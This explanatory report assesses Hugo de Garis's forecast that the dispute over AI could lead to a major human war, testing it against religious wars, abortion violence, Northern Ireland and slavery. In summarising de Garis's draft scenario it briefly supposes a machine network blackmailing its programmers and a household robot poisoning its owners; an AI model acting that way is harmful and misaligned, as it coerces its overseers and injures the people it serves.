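# Could the divide over AI lead to a major war? The comparison with Europe's wars of religion

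## The question, and the two answers people give

In the political dispute over artificial intelligence (AI), supporters want companies and governments to build more capable systems, while opponents want them to stop or accept sharp limits. Most of the public belongs to neither group. Some writers expect the dispute to end in a large war, while others expect it to remain a matter for elections, courts and demonstrations, as most moral disputes do today. The war in question is one that people or states would fight with each other because they disagree about AI, not one that AI systems would wage on people.

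The computer scientist Hugo de Garis, who once directed the Artificial Brain Lab at Xiamen University in China, has predicted such a war for decades. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), he expected engineers to build brain-like computers within one or two human generations, and he expected those machines to raise the main global political issue of the century. His book *The Artilect War*, which he drafted in 2001 and published in 2005, names the two sides. Cosmists want to build "artilects" (short for "artificial intellects"), machines vastly more intelligent than any human, and Terrans want to stop them. De Garis calls their quarrel a "bitter ideological dispute" and thinks it could kill billions of people before 2100.

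His claim varies in strength. In the book's glossary he writes that the dispute will "very probably" lead to a major war, but elsewhere in the book he grants that a war is not certain. De Garis and Halioris (2009) wrote only that the debate has the potential to cause "conflict on a global scale". The difference matters because a single precedent may show that a war could happen, but showing that one is very probable requires some idea of how often such quarrels end in war.

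### The two arguments

People who doubt the prediction can point to other quarrels that run just as deep. Set out as premises, the argument from abortion goes like this:

1. Abortion and religion divide people as bitterly as almost any subject can, because many on each side believe that lives, basic rights or souls are at stake.
2. Disputes of this kind have not produced large wars.
3. The dispute over AI is a dispute of this kind.
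4. Therefore the dispute over AI will probably not produce a large war either.

The abortion example is stronger than it may first appear. Many opponents of abortion believe that the law permits killing on an enormous scale, and many defenders believe that a ban would take away a woman's control over her own body. Neither side sees an obvious compromise, and the dispute has lasted more than half a century in the United States. A few opponents of abortion have committed murder, but no armies have formed, which suggests that bitterness alone is not enough to cause a war.

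The second premise is much weaker for religion, which has produced large wars in some places and centuries but not in others. Slavery also divided Americans over a moral question, and that division ended in a civil war, so anyone who reasons from abortion to AI needs to explain why abortion is the closer match.

The argument from Europe starts from a different precedent:

1. Supporters and opponents of AI are forming two powerful ideologies, and each regards the other's victory as a catastrophe.
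2. Two powerful and bitterly opposed ideologies can escalate to war, even where most people would prefer peace.
3. Europe between 1546 and 1648 is an example: Catholics and Protestants fought a series of wars, the last of which killed millions.
4. Therefore the dispute over AI can escalate to a large war.

De Garis defends the first two premises and a bolder conclusion. The European precedent adds something to his case because the graph he uses to project his death toll begins only in the nineteenth century. But a single precedent shows only that ideological quarrels can become large wars, not how often they do. Historians also disagree about how much of the fighting in Europe was over belief rather than territory, dynasty and the power of princes.

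The two conclusions are compatible, since a large war over AI could be both possible and improbable. The two camps actually disagree about why one bitter quarrel stayed in the courts while another led to war, and about which set of conditions the dispute over AI resembles.

### What de Garis's critics have replied

De Garis's best-known critics have mostly argued instead that AI itself will turn out well. In 2009 he debated J. Storrs Hall, then president of the Foresight Institute, at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of human ability). According to *Debate on AGI* (2009), a notice from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Hall's position was that rising machine intelligence would create a utopia, while de Garis's was that it would bring the most passionate war in human history.

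These positions are about somewhat different things. Hall's claim was about what the machines would do for people, but a war between people depends on what the opponents of AI believe beforehand. If Hall is right about the utopia but fails to convince them, they have as much reason to fight as before.

The same difficulty arises with Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and perhaps de Garis's most persistent debating partner. Both men think humanity should build artilects, but they disagree about the politics, because Goertzel expects the machines to arrive peacefully. They discussed the matter at the annual Future Day event in 2025 and again in 2026, when the organisers asked whether an artilect war is inevitable. The conversation in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Ben Goertzel responds* later turns to the moral motivation of AI and whether a superintelligence would be indifferent or compassionate.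 Compassionate machines would remove the danger of a war between machines and humans, but they would reduce the danger of a war among humans only if opponents came to trust in that compassion before the machines existed.

De Garis had already given this answer to a reader whose letter he prints in *The Artilect War*. The reader thought he exaggerated the chance of war, and pointed out that humans feel no urge to exterminate apes merely because humans have evolved past them. De Garis replied that this view was naive because it rests on trust. Terran leaders may hope for the best, he wrote, but they will plan for the worst. This is a plausible description of how governments treat threats to survival, and it counts against Hall and Goertzel as much as against the letter-writer.

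A second reader, who had heard de Garis speak at the University of Melbourne, raised a more damaging objection. Artilects might join human life so gradually that people come to regard them as "one of us", and people might stop thinking that being human requires a human body. The two camps would then never form. De Garis answered that most mothers would recoil from modifying their babies. This may be true, but it shows only that many people would refuse the technology for themselves, and plenty of people refuse technologies without taking up arms against those who use them.

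Kris Notaro (2014), in *Transhumanism*, makes a similar case for gradual acceptance. Brains already run on antidepressants and caffeine, he writes, and most people may come to regard gene therapy for the mind or a wireless link to a computer as equally normal. He also thought in 2014 that conscious computers were a long way off, but that would only delay a quarrel over them. Much of the rest of the essay asks each side not to start a war and to talk on equal terms, which is good advice but not evidence about what people will do. Notaro sums up his view as "Transhumanism and posthumanism is inevitable, but a Gigadeath war is not", where transhumanism means the use of technology to take human beings beyond their present limits. The first half of that sentence makes the second harder to believe, because opponents who hear that the outcome they fear is inevitable have little left to negotiate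 about.

Notaro concedes that some extremist groups might rebel against new technology if they took the warnings about AI seriously. He and de Garis therefore disagree more about how much violence there will be than about whether there will be any.

### Three levels of violence

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "war", which people use for anything from a string of bombings to the deaths of billions. This report distinguishes between violence short of war, war, and major war. Researchers who compile data on conflict usually count fighting as a war once it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. The threshold for a major war, chosen for convenience, is a million deaths, including deaths from hunger and disease.

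| Level | What counts | Example | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign of violence | Repeated attacks by individuals or small groups, with deaths in the tens or fewer | Ted Kaczynski's bombs against people he associated with modern technology, United States, 1978–1995 | 3 |
| War | Organised fighting with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year | The Cristero War, in which Catholic rebels fought a government that enforced anticlerical laws, Mexico, 1926–1929 | About 90,000, on a common estimate |
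| Major war | A war that kills at least a million people | The Thirty Years' War, central Europe, 1618–1648 | Roughly 4.5 to 8 million, on common estimates |

The levels do not cover every case. The conflict in Northern Ireland killed about 3,500 people over three decades, far too many for a campaign of violence as defined here, but even its worst year had well under 1,000 deaths.

Whether the comparison with abortion is reassuring depends on the scale of violence. It offers no reassurance about a campaign of violence, since opponents of abortion have carried one out, and Kaczynski carried out another against technology. Abortion has not led to a war, which supports the sceptics, but religion has, and recently enough that people who remembered the Cristero War saw the first computers. The sceptics are also right that abortion has not led to a major war, but major wars are so rare that the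 absence of one from any single quarrel is weak evidence.

De Garis's own forecast is far above all three levels. A war that killed a billion people would be a thousand times deadlier than the threshold for a major war. In *The Artilect War*, he estimates that about 200 million people died for political reasons in the twentieth century, including in purges and genocides, so even one billion deaths would be five times that total. Readers may reasonably find his forecast hard to believe, but showing that billions of deaths are improbable would not show that a war killing two million is improbable too.

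De Garis's sense of scale also affects which alternatives he counts as more hopeful. In one such scenario, which he rejects as unrealistic, Terrans win "at minor cost to humanity" by killing all the Cosmists before they can organise. He puts the death toll at "only a few million". That would be a one-sided slaughter rather than a war, but it would still kill more people than many past wars did.

### From disagreement to major war

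Five things usually have to happen before a disagreement becomes a major war, and most replies to de Garis in effect deny that one of them would happen.

1. **Two organised camps.** Opinions in a survey do not fight. People have to join bodies with leaders, money and some means of discipline, and enough of the uncommitted public has to follow them. The Melbourne listener and Notaro both doubt that this will happen. So did another of de Garis's correspondents, who suggested that machines might advance so quickly that events would overtake the debate. De Garis accepts the logic of this. If less than about five years separate the first signs of real machine intelligence from its explosive growth, he expects no war between Cosmists and Terrans.

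2. **A stake that neither side will share.** Many quarrels end in a division of whatever is in dispute. Supporters and opponents of AI might, for instance, agree to permit some systems and forbid others. De Garis thinks that Terrans will accept only zero risk, which rules out any such bargain. Hal Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, drew attention to a different possibility in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec also imagined the machines departing for space, but he expected a period of stability to follow, in which they left the Earth alone. De Garis expects the Terrans to hunt the Cosmists down.

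3. **Armed force on both sides.** If only one side has weapons, the result may be repression or massacre, and if neither has more than a few bombers, it is a campaign of violence. For a war, both camps need soldiers, which in practice means that they must raise an army, split an existing one or win control of a state. This is a demanding step for a movement of citizens, and far less demanding for a government that already has an army and adopts the cause.

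4. **A reason to strike early.** Two armed camps can face each other for decades without fighting. The danger rises when one of them expects to be weaker later and prefers to fight now, a choice that scholars call preventive war. De Garis gives the Terrans precisely this motive. Against human Cosmists they have "at least a 50-50 chance", he writes, and against advanced artilects they have none.

5. **Outside powers joining in.** A local war often becomes a major one when neighbours send money and armies, as Denmark, Sweden and France did during the Thirty Years' War. De Garis has little need of this step, because his scenario already sets most of the Earth against a colony in space. Nor is it strictly necessary. The Taiping Rebellion in China, which a religious movement began in 1850, killed some 20 million people by most estimates, and foreign forces played only a small part.

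A chain of this kind can make a war look very unlikely. If each of the five steps had a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five would be about 3 per cent. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. At 80 per cent for each step, the chance of all five is about 33 per cent. The steps also affect one another, so it would be a mistake to estimate each one separately. If supporters of AI arm themselves because they fear their opponents, the opponents have a new reason to strike early, and a foreign government that had ignored the quarrel may decide that it is no longer safe to do so.

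## De Garis's prediction of a war over AI

De Garis developed his prediction over about twenty years and became more pessimistic. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), he called for a world conference on which species should rule the planet. In a companion article written the same year, he already described the two hostile camps, but he suggested that spacecraft might offer a way out by carrying the Cosmists to a distant planet, where they could build their machines and live with the results. By the time of *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), he saw "no way out of a gigadeath artilect war", where gigadeath means deaths in the billions.

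The fullest accounts are the 2001 draft of *The Artilect War* and a 2008 conference paper with the same title. Both give the same reasons why people would fight, but rather different descriptions of how the fighting would begin.

### What the three camps want

For the Cosmists, building artilects is close to a religious duty. They see humanity as a step toward a higher form of life, and they are willing to risk human extinction to create it. De Garis expects the most fanatical of them to value a single artilect above a billion human lives. He counts himself a Cosmist at heart, though not a fanatical one, and says he wrote the book so that the public could stop people like him if it wanted to.

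The Terrans want the human species to survive and remain dominant. De Garis gives them several arguments, including an inherited fear of anything unfamiliar, but the most interesting is that nobody could predict how an artificial brain would behave. He believed that engineers could build something as complex as a brain only by what he calls evolutionary engineering, in which they change circuits at random, test them, keep the ones that perform best, and repeat. This method can produce a working circuit that nobody understands. Cosmists would then be unable to give a credible estimate of the risk of extermination, and Terrans would take that as a reason to accept no risk at all. This part of the argument still applies, because although engineers now train AI systems in a different way, they cannot reliably predict a large system's behaviour from its internal structure.

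A third group, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Some hope this will end the dispute, since nobody would need to fear artilects if everybody became one. De Garis replies that the plan works only if everybody changes at the same speed. He calculates that a few cubic millimetres of added circuitry would process vastly more information than the rest of the brain. Terrans would see the result as an artilect in human disguise, and would find it more frightening than an ordinary machine because nobody could recognise it at a distance.

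De Garis thinks compromise fails because the decision whether to build artilects is "binary". He doesn't think exile would help either, because artilects on a distant planet could come back. But his own position is a compromise. He opposes halting research now because he expects brain-like computers to be useful and fairly safe for another 30 years or more, and he wants humanity to decide later whether to go further. In the scenario he finds most plausible, governments allow machines up to a level they consider safe and ban anything above it. The two sides could bargain over where to set that level. He has better grounds for saying that such a bargain would be hard to enforce, since he imagines people might one day build artilects in their basements.

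He also concedes in the draft that he describes the two camps in "very stark, black and white terms, for dramatic effect". He writes that most people probably have some sympathy with both.

### From household robots to war

Both versions of the story begin with household robots. People buy them to clean, teach and keep them company, each model is smarter than the last, and the owners start to wonder how smart the machines will become. De Garis does not expect this alone to cause a crisis. He thinks people are adaptable enough to get used even to alarming machines, provided nobody gets hurt.

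In the 2008 version of *The Artilect War*, public unease leads to the formation of Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg political parties. Extremists then assassinate the heads of companies that build artificial brains, and sabotage and burn robot factories. The attacks of 2026 on people and companies building AI would belong to this stage. De Garis thinks a world government is likely to exist by the middle of the century. The Terrans, who fear that they will soon be too late, seize control of it and begin to kill Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million. But the Cosmists have followed the Terrans' arguments and expect the attack. They strike back with their own weapons, and the war kills billions.

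In the draft's longer scenario, machines first do something terrible, such as a household robot poisoning its owners or a network of machines blackmailing its programmers. The public demands a ban, and the United Nations attempts one. A few countries whose economies depend on robots refuse, perhaps under an embargo, until further accidents change their minds. By then nearly every government on Earth has adopted Terran policies, and the police spy on suspected Cosmists in their homes. A secret society of rich and brilliant Cosmists then sets up a colony of several hundred people on an asteroid, disguised as a mining company or a religious order, and arms it with weapons such as plagues of microscopic robots. When the Terrans discover the colony and threaten to destroy it, the colony threatens the Earth in return.

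Each version leaves out the step that most needs explaining. In the paper, the Cosmists have "their own weapons and military", but de Garis does not say how a political party acquired an army under a world government. In the draft, each side can devastate the other, which de Garis compares to the nuclear stand-off between the United States and the Soviet Union. He then writes "Imagine now that a war does break out", without saying why deterrence would fail.

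The world government also has opposite roles in the two versions. According to the draft's glossary, a global state will "banish major wars from the planet", but in the paper the Terrans use one to carry out a massacre.

Earlier in the draft, De Garis describes a more believable source of armed Cosmists. He expects the United States and China to protect their military laboratories even if most citizens oppose the work, because neither government could risk letting the other get ahead. If so, the supporters of AI would not need a secret army, because they would already have the forces of two states. This is hard to reconcile with his expectation that every government will eventually turn Terran, and he makes little attempt to do so.

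### The audience votes

De Garis's evidence that people would divide into two camps comes from his lectures. At the end of a talk he would ask the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might decide to wipe it out. He had expected about 10 per cent to vote yes, but the votes usually fell between 40/60 and 60/40. He concluded that such an even split would make the conflict more bitter.

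The votes do show that a good many people, after hearing the case, will say yes to a question that mentions the extinction of their species. This is surprising, and it counts against the assumption that Cosmists would always be a handful of eccentrics. But people who choose to attend a lecture on godlike machines are probably more interested in them than most, and they had just heard a speaker who calls failing to build them a cosmic tragedy. De Garis does not report how many audiences he polled or how large they were, but larger audiences would not have represented the public any better, because their members would still have chosen to attend.

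A vote without consequences is also weak evidence of who would fight. De Garis noticed that most of his listeners were, like himself, "highly ambivalent", and he suggests in the draft that the issue may be so divisive because nearly everyone has both impulses. It seems more likely that ambivalence makes the issue less divisive, because people who feel the pull of both sides are harder for either to recruit. If most people are ambivalent, much of the public would probably remain uncommitted.

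De Garis does not rely on the even split when he describes the war. In the draft he expects most people to side with the Terrans "when push really comes to shove", because fear is a stronger emotion than awe. Such a lopsided division could still lead to violence, but would be more likely to end in repression than in a war between equals.

### The graph of war deaths

The forecast of billions of deaths rests on a graph in the 2008 paper. The graph plots the deaths in three wars: 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second World War. De Garis extends the curve to the late twenty-first century and arrives at billions.

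The projected death toll depends almost entirely on how deaths are assumed to grow. If they grow by a constant percentage each year from 1815 to 1945 and beyond, his figures imply that a war in 2090 would kill between about 4 and 17 billion people. The upper figure is more than the number of people demographers expect to be alive then. If deaths instead rise by a constant amount each year, the same figures imply between about 100 and 210 million. His starting figure, for the Napoleonic Wars, is also doubtful, since historians' estimates usually run from about three to six million once they include civilians. Starting from five million, constant percentage growth gives between roughly 650 million and 2.8 billion deaths.

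The graph's upward trend also depends on which wars de Garis chose. A line through record-breaking wars always rises, because each new record is by definition higher than the last. De Garis leaves out the Taiping Rebellion, which killed about as many people in the middle of the nineteenth century as his graph gives for the First World War. Including it makes the line flat for half a century. The graph also stops in 1945, although he published it in 2008, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War.

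Researchers who use fuller data have found no clear trend in either direction. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that their sizes and timing were consistent with a process that had not changed over that period. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), likewise found no evidence that wars had become less deadly once they started. Both were mainly testing the claim that war is in decline, but the lack of a trend counts equally against de Garis's prediction, which depends on a steep rise.

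This work is not reassuring, however, because most wars are small, a very few account for most of the deaths, and the next record could far exceed the last. In *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb studied some two thousand years of wars and argued that the average toll of the largest recorded ones understates the true danger. Clauset's model can also be applied to de Garis's figure of a billion deaths. If wars continue as they have since 1823, the median wait for one with that many battle deaths is about 1,300 years, with very wide uncertainty.

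De Garis could fairly object that wars will not continue as they have, because weapons will be more powerful. Nuclear weapons already support that argument, but it does not depend on the graph. The graph also does not show whether AI will cause a war, because De Garis calls billions the "characteristic number of deaths" in any major war of the late twenty-first century, whatever people are fighting about.

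### Climbing time

De Garis's prediction of a war between humans over AI depends on machines not advancing too quickly. He calls the years from their first signs of real intelligence to its explosive growth the "climbing time". If this were less than about five years, he thought, the only possible war would be between humans and artilects. He expected the public and governments to need five to ten years to "really get moving", and thought a debate could turn into a war within ten years.

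De Garis told a reader that he expected the rise in machine intelligence to take decades, and in the glossary of the draft he wrote "a good 10 years, and probably a lot longer". He expected it to be slow because engineers would have to copy the human brain, which neuroscientists would decipher only one piece at a time. He also thought the rise would not begin before about 2030, by which time spaceflight should be cheap enough for the Cosmists to leave the Earth.

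Neither assumption has held up. The leading AI systems of 2026 learned mostly from text and other data, without a detailed map of the brain, and they have improved quickly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a system can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the figure at about three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is the longest that METR trusts its current tests to measure. That is about eight doublings in three years. The tasks are mostly in software, so the figures are not evidence that machines are catching up with people at everything.

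It is still unclear how long the climb will last. If it began with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, de Garis's five years will end in late 2027 and his ten years in 2032. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, the kind of system that might begin the explosive growth de Garis had in mind. This is a company's target rather than a forecast, and independent experts are more cautious. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median expert estimate of 2050 for AI that outperforms top professionals in nearly all mental work, assuming that it arrives this century. The climb would take a little over five years on OpenAI's timetable and almost thirty on the experts'.

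A fast climb would rule out most of de Garis's story. A Cosmist colony on an asteroid could not exist by 2028 or 2032, and Cosmists who stayed on Earth could, he writes, "easily be nuked in a first strike". The debate he predicted has already begun, sooner than he expected. Within four years of ChatGPT's release, legislators and the heads of AI companies were arguing in public about whether to slow down. But a citizens' movement would struggle to raise an army in so short a time, so a fast climb makes a civil war over AI less likely. It does much less to prevent a war between states, because governments already have armies.

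### Eight ways to avoid the war

Near the end of the draft, de Garis lists eight ways humanity might avoid the catastrophe and explains why he finds none of them credible.

| Outcome | Why de Garis rejects it | Problem with his reason |
|---|---|---|
| Terrans kill the Cosmists before they can organise | Cosmists will see the conflict coming first and prepare for it | He expects nearly all governments to turn Terran, which would favour a quick Terran victory |
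| People get used to artilects, which then leave the Earth | Terran leaders would not accept the risk | If change is gradual, there may be no moment at which leaders feel forced to act |
| Cosmism becomes so unpopular that it dies out | A few hundred determined experts could carry on | A few hundred people are a problem for the police unless they can threaten the whole Earth |
| Everybody becomes a cyborg | Millions of people would refuse | He is probably right, and admits that this outcome is "harder to judge" |
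| Cosmists escape into deep space and die there | They would plan too carefully to fail | Nobody has yet shown that a colony in deep space can survive at all |
| Cosmists escape and build artilects, which leave the solar system | Billions of Terrans would invent a way to catch them | He says that this one "might just be the one that happens in reality" |
| Cosmists escape and build artilects, which die out or kill each other | Terrans would not gamble on it | They could intervene only if they found the colony in time |
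| Artilects from elsewhere in the universe destroy the new ones | They would care more about artilects than about humans | None, but the outcome is too fanciful to need a reply |

In several of these cases, he answers a question about what will happen with a claim about what Terrans will tolerate. Terran leaders might well refuse to live beside artilects, but that would not give them the power to remove the risk. Governments that feared a nuclear war have lived with their rivals' missiles for decades because attacking seemed worse. De Garis's Terrans face a similar choice, since the war he predicts could itself kill most of humanity. They would have better odds against human Cosmists than against artilects, but that gives them a reason to fight only if they are fairly sure that artilects would attack.

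De Garis finds each of the eight outcomes "not very probable" and concludes that the war is very probable. That conclusion does not follow, because the outcomes are mostly alternatives to one another and their probabilities add up. If each had only a 10 per cent chance (an invented figure), humanity would have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding the war.

Half of de Garis's list consists of Cosmists escaping into deep space, and it omits more ordinary possibilities. Researchers might find a way to show that advanced machines are safe, or progress might stall for so long that people lose interest. The list also omits the short climbing time, although de Garis accepts that it would prevent a war between humans. The most serious omission is a treaty. The two sides might negotiate a limit and inspect each other's laboratories, as the nuclear powers did with some of their weapons. De Garis does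 consider a worldwide ban, but only as something that Terrans impose and Cosmists evade, not as a settlement that both might prefer to fighting.

### The question of who should own capital

De Garis's favourite historical comparison is with communism. He writes in the 2008 paper that the question of who should own capital dominated the politics of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and led to the Cold War, and that the question of whether to build artilects will dominate the twenty-first. He thinks the dispute over artilects will be more passionate because humanity's survival is at stake.

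The comparison with capitalists and communists is a good one, but it does not support a prediction of billions of deaths. The two formed organised camps, and both thought the other's victory would be a disaster. Each side had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other's cities. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other before the Soviet side collapsed. Luck may have played a part, since the two governments came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

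The dispute over capital contributed to wars elsewhere. By most estimates, the wars in Korea and Vietnam each killed more than a million people, enough to count as major wars. In each, local enemies fought over who should govern a divided country, and the great powers supplied weapons, money and in some cases troops. Before the Cold War, the Russian Civil War of 1917–1922 had killed at least seven million people, mostly through hunger and disease. Nationalism and the struggle for power also drove these conflicts, but the dispute over capital determined many of the alliances. If the dispute over AI followed the same pattern, the most likely result would be wars in weaker or divided countries, with death tolls in the millions, while the strongest states avoided fighting each other directly.

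The comparison fails because De Garis's Terrans cannot wait. An American government that disliked communism could contain it and wait, and that policy worked. The Terrans therefore have a stronger motive to strike first than either side had in the Cold War. This motive supports his prediction better than the votes or the graph do.

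## Why abortion has not led to war, and why slavery did

People who doubt that AI could lead to a major war usually argue from a dispute within a single country, and their best example is abortion in the United States. Anyone who accepts the death toll in Steupert's *Abortions Killed 1,129,000 Babies in America in 2025* (2026), an article on an anti-abortion news site, believes that one year of abortion kills more people than the whole American Civil War did, yet hardly any of these people have taken up arms. Their restraint is a good guide to AI only if the reasons for it also apply to the dispute over AI, and some of them might not.

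### The record of violence over abortion

The National Abortion Federation, an association of abortion providers, has collected reports of attacks since 1977. Its *2024 Violence & Disruption Report* counts 11 murders, 26 attempted murders, 42 bombings and 203 arsons up to the end of 2024. The *2025 Violence & Disruption Report* adds four arsons, bringing the total to 207, and lists no new murders or bombings.

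This is a campaign of violence, far below the level of a war. Eleven murders in 48 years is an average of about one every four years, but seven took place between 1993 and 1998, and the last three in 2015, when a gunman attacked a clinic in Colorado.

Most of the incidents clinics report are less deadly. Protesters have blockaded clinics more than 1,000 times since 1977, and police made nearly 34,000 arrests at those blockades. In 2025 death threats rose from 38 to 81 and blockades from one to six. Reports of harassment rose from about 1,900 to nearly 70,000, but some 65,000 of them came from a single online campaign against a clinic in Boulder, Colorado. *Death Threats Against Abortion Providers Doubled Last Year* (2026) notes that part of the general rise may also be due to more clinics answering the survey than in the year before.

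The National Abortion Federation thinks its counts are too low, because some clinics are not members and exhausted staff stop filing reports. It is probably right about threats and picketing, but it is much less likely to have undercounted murders, since police and newspapers record those independently.

Anti-abortion violence continues. *An Arson in Ohio, a Test Case for Punishing Patients* (2026) reports that an arsonist seriously damaged a clinic in Cleveland in April 2026. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *The Violent History of the Anti-Abortion Movement* calls terror one of the movement's most effective weapons. That may be right, since threats can make doctors stop performing abortions even if nobody is killed, but a movement can terrorise its opponents for decades without coming close to a war.

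### What has kept abortion below war

The dispute over abortion has gone through the first two steps from disagreement to war. It has two organised camps, and many people on each side refuse to compromise on what is at stake. It has not reached the third step, because neither camp has an armed force. Several conditions help explain this, though some explain less than they first appear to.

One reason abortion has not led to war is that the two sides live among each other, and it is difficult to raise an army against neighbours who might change their minds. The states with bans are mostly conservative, but all of them contain many people who support legal abortion. In 2022 voters in Kansas, which reliably chooses Republicans for president, voted by about 59 per cent to 41 against removing abortion rights from the state constitution. Families and congregations divide over the question too.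 The sociologist Ziad Munson, who interviewed activists for *The Making of Pro-Life Activists* (2008), found that many had been undecided or even in favour of abortion rights before friends or acquaintances drew them into the movement.

Research on ethnic conflict supports this, at least by analogy. Monica Duffy Toft's *The Geography of Ethnic Violence* (2003) found that groups concentrated in one region were much more likely to fight for independence than groups scattered among other people. A concentrated group can hold and govern territory, which it needs in order to secede. Living side by side mainly prevents the kind of killing that needs a front line. Neighbors can still kill each other, as they did in the fighting over slavery in Kansas.

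Neither camp has a government prepared to fight for it, either. State governments do take sides, and their disputes have sharpened since 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that had protected abortion nationwide. In 2025 Louisiana asked New York to hand over a doctor it accused of prescribing abortion pills to a Louisiana patient, and New York's governor refused. The two states have since argued through lawyers. Both have National Guard units, but nobody has seriously proposed using them.

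The federal government has treated violence at clinics as a crime. In 1994, after the murder of a doctor in Florida, Congress passed the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act, which made it a federal offence to use force, threats or obstruction against patients and staff. The National Abortion Federation credits the law with a 30 per cent fall in violence. The federation is an interested party and only compared violence before and after the law, so the true effect could be smaller.

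Recent events are a rough test of how much policing matters. In 2025 President Trump pardoned 23 people convicted under the law, and the Justice Department said it would enforce the law at abortion clinics only in "extraordinary circumstances". Two of those pardoned joined an invasion of a Pennsylvania clinic that July, and other activists founded a new group to revive mass blockades. Weaker enforcement seems to have encouraged obstruction and threats, but nothing in the record suggests that it has brought anyone closer to raising an army.

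The losing side in the abortion dispute has always had another chance. Opponents of abortion lost in the Supreme Court in 1973 and won there 49 years later. After defenders of abortion rights lost in 2022, they turned to the states. Ohio's voters put abortion rights into their state constitution in 2023. New York's voters did the same in 2024, according to McPhillips (2026) in *Abortion clinics are closing*. *Extremism Surges While Advocates Fight Back* (2026) reports that opponents filed a new lawsuit against the Ohio amendment in May 2026, and that abortion rights suffered defeats that spring in Georgia's judicial elections and Indiana's highest court.

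The timing of the murders fits this explanation. In 1992 the Supreme Court reaffirmed the right to abortion, and voters elected a president who supported it. The worst years of killing began a few months later, when the legal route must have looked closed to opponents. Joshua Wilson, in *The Street Politics of Abortion* (2013), traces how the movement later shifted its effort from the pavement outside clinics to courts and legislatures. But arsons and death threats also rose immediately after the movement's victory in 2022, so success as well as despair may provoke its extremists.

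Because abortion laws differ between states, each side has somewhere to live under rules it accepts, and some patients can avoid a ban by travelling. In 2023 nearly one in five abortion patients crossed a state line. Differing laws help women who can afford the journey, but they do little for opponents of abortion, who believe that a killing in New York is as bad as one in Texas. State laws on slavery also differed for more than 70 years before the United States went to war over it.

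The main anti-abortion organisations also condemn killings. The largest, the National Right to Life Committee, did so when an activist murdered the Kansas doctor George Tiller in 2009. A few people have defended killing, including Paul Hill, a former minister who shot dead a doctor and his escort in Florida in 1994. Hill argued that anyone may use force to save an innocent life, and he urged others to do the same. Millions of people say they believe that abortion kills an innocent person, and Hill's argument follows fairly directly from that belief, but almost none of them have acted on it.

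One possible explanation is that many people who call abortion murder do not believe it in quite the way they believe that shooting a neighbour is murder. Another is that they do believe it but think that killing would be wrong or would set back their cause. A third, which matters more for AI, is that opponents of abortion are trying to save other people's lives and are not in danger themselves. Opponents of AI who expect it to kill everyone think that they and their children would die too, so the comparison with abortion may understate how far some of them would go.

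### Religion today, and Northern Ireland

Much the same conditions keep religious difference peaceful in most of today's democracies. Believers of different faiths share cities and workplaces, and no church commands an army. Some political parties span the old divisions, such as Germany's Christian Democratic Union, which Catholics and Protestants founded together after the Second World War. Less is also at stake when one side loses power. In early modern Europe, losing power to the other confession could mean losing the right to worship, but a Protestant who loses an election to a Catholic today does not expect that.

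Democracy does not guarantee peace, however. In 2002, riots between Hindus and Muslims in the Indian state of Gujarat killed more than 1,000 people by the government's own count, though they were massacres rather than battles between armies.

Among the rich democracies of the West, Northern Ireland went furthest toward war. The *Sutton Index of Deaths*, compiled by Malcolm Sutton, lists 3,532 deaths between July 1969 and the end of 2001. That total comes from the yearly table published by CAIN, an online archive about the conflict. Annual deaths rose from 16 in 1969 to a peak of 480 in 1972, and never exceeded 121 after 1976.

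These totals are small compared with the threshold for a war, but Northern Ireland had only about 1.5 million people, so the deaths in 1972 amounted to roughly one person in 3,000. The same share of the American population today would be more than 100,000 people.

Several conditions that restrain the abortion dispute were weak or missing in Northern Ireland. Many working-class districts were almost entirely Catholic or Protestant, and each side had paramilitary groups with guns and explosives. The Catholic minority could hope for little from elections, because the same Protestant-led party governed from 1921 until Britain suspended the province's parliament in 1972. The quarrel was also less about doctrine than about whether the territory should belong to Britain or Ireland, a question that is harder to leave to individual conscience.

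Other conditions also helped contain the conflict in Northern Ireland. The British army was far stronger than any paramilitary group, the Irish government stayed out of the fighting, and for most of the conflict the larger Irish nationalist party in Northern Ireland rejected violence. The 1998 settlement guaranteed both communities a share of power and left the question of the border to a future majority, so each side could again hope to prevail later.

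### How slavery became a war

The quarrel over American slavery was as much a moral one as that over abortion, and for decades it also stayed within politics. Barry Weingast (2002), in *Institutions and Political Commitment*, attributes this to what he calls the balance rule. Congress admitted free and slave states in pairs, so from 1796 the North and South had the same number of senators, and the South could block any law against slavery. Since such laws could not pass, most Northern politicians saw little point in proposing them.

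Between 1850 and 1861 the arrangement came apart in stages:

- **1850.** Congress admitted California as a free state without a slave state to match it. In return, settlers in New Mexico and Utah could choose whether to allow slavery, and a harsher law obliged Northerners to help return people who had escaped from it.
- **1854.** A new law let settlers in Kansas vote on slavery, and both sides rushed to send people there. Northerners who wanted to keep slavery out of the western territories founded the Republican Party.
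- **1857.** In the Dred Scott case, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had no power to ban slavery in the territories. This made the Republicans' central aim unconstitutional.
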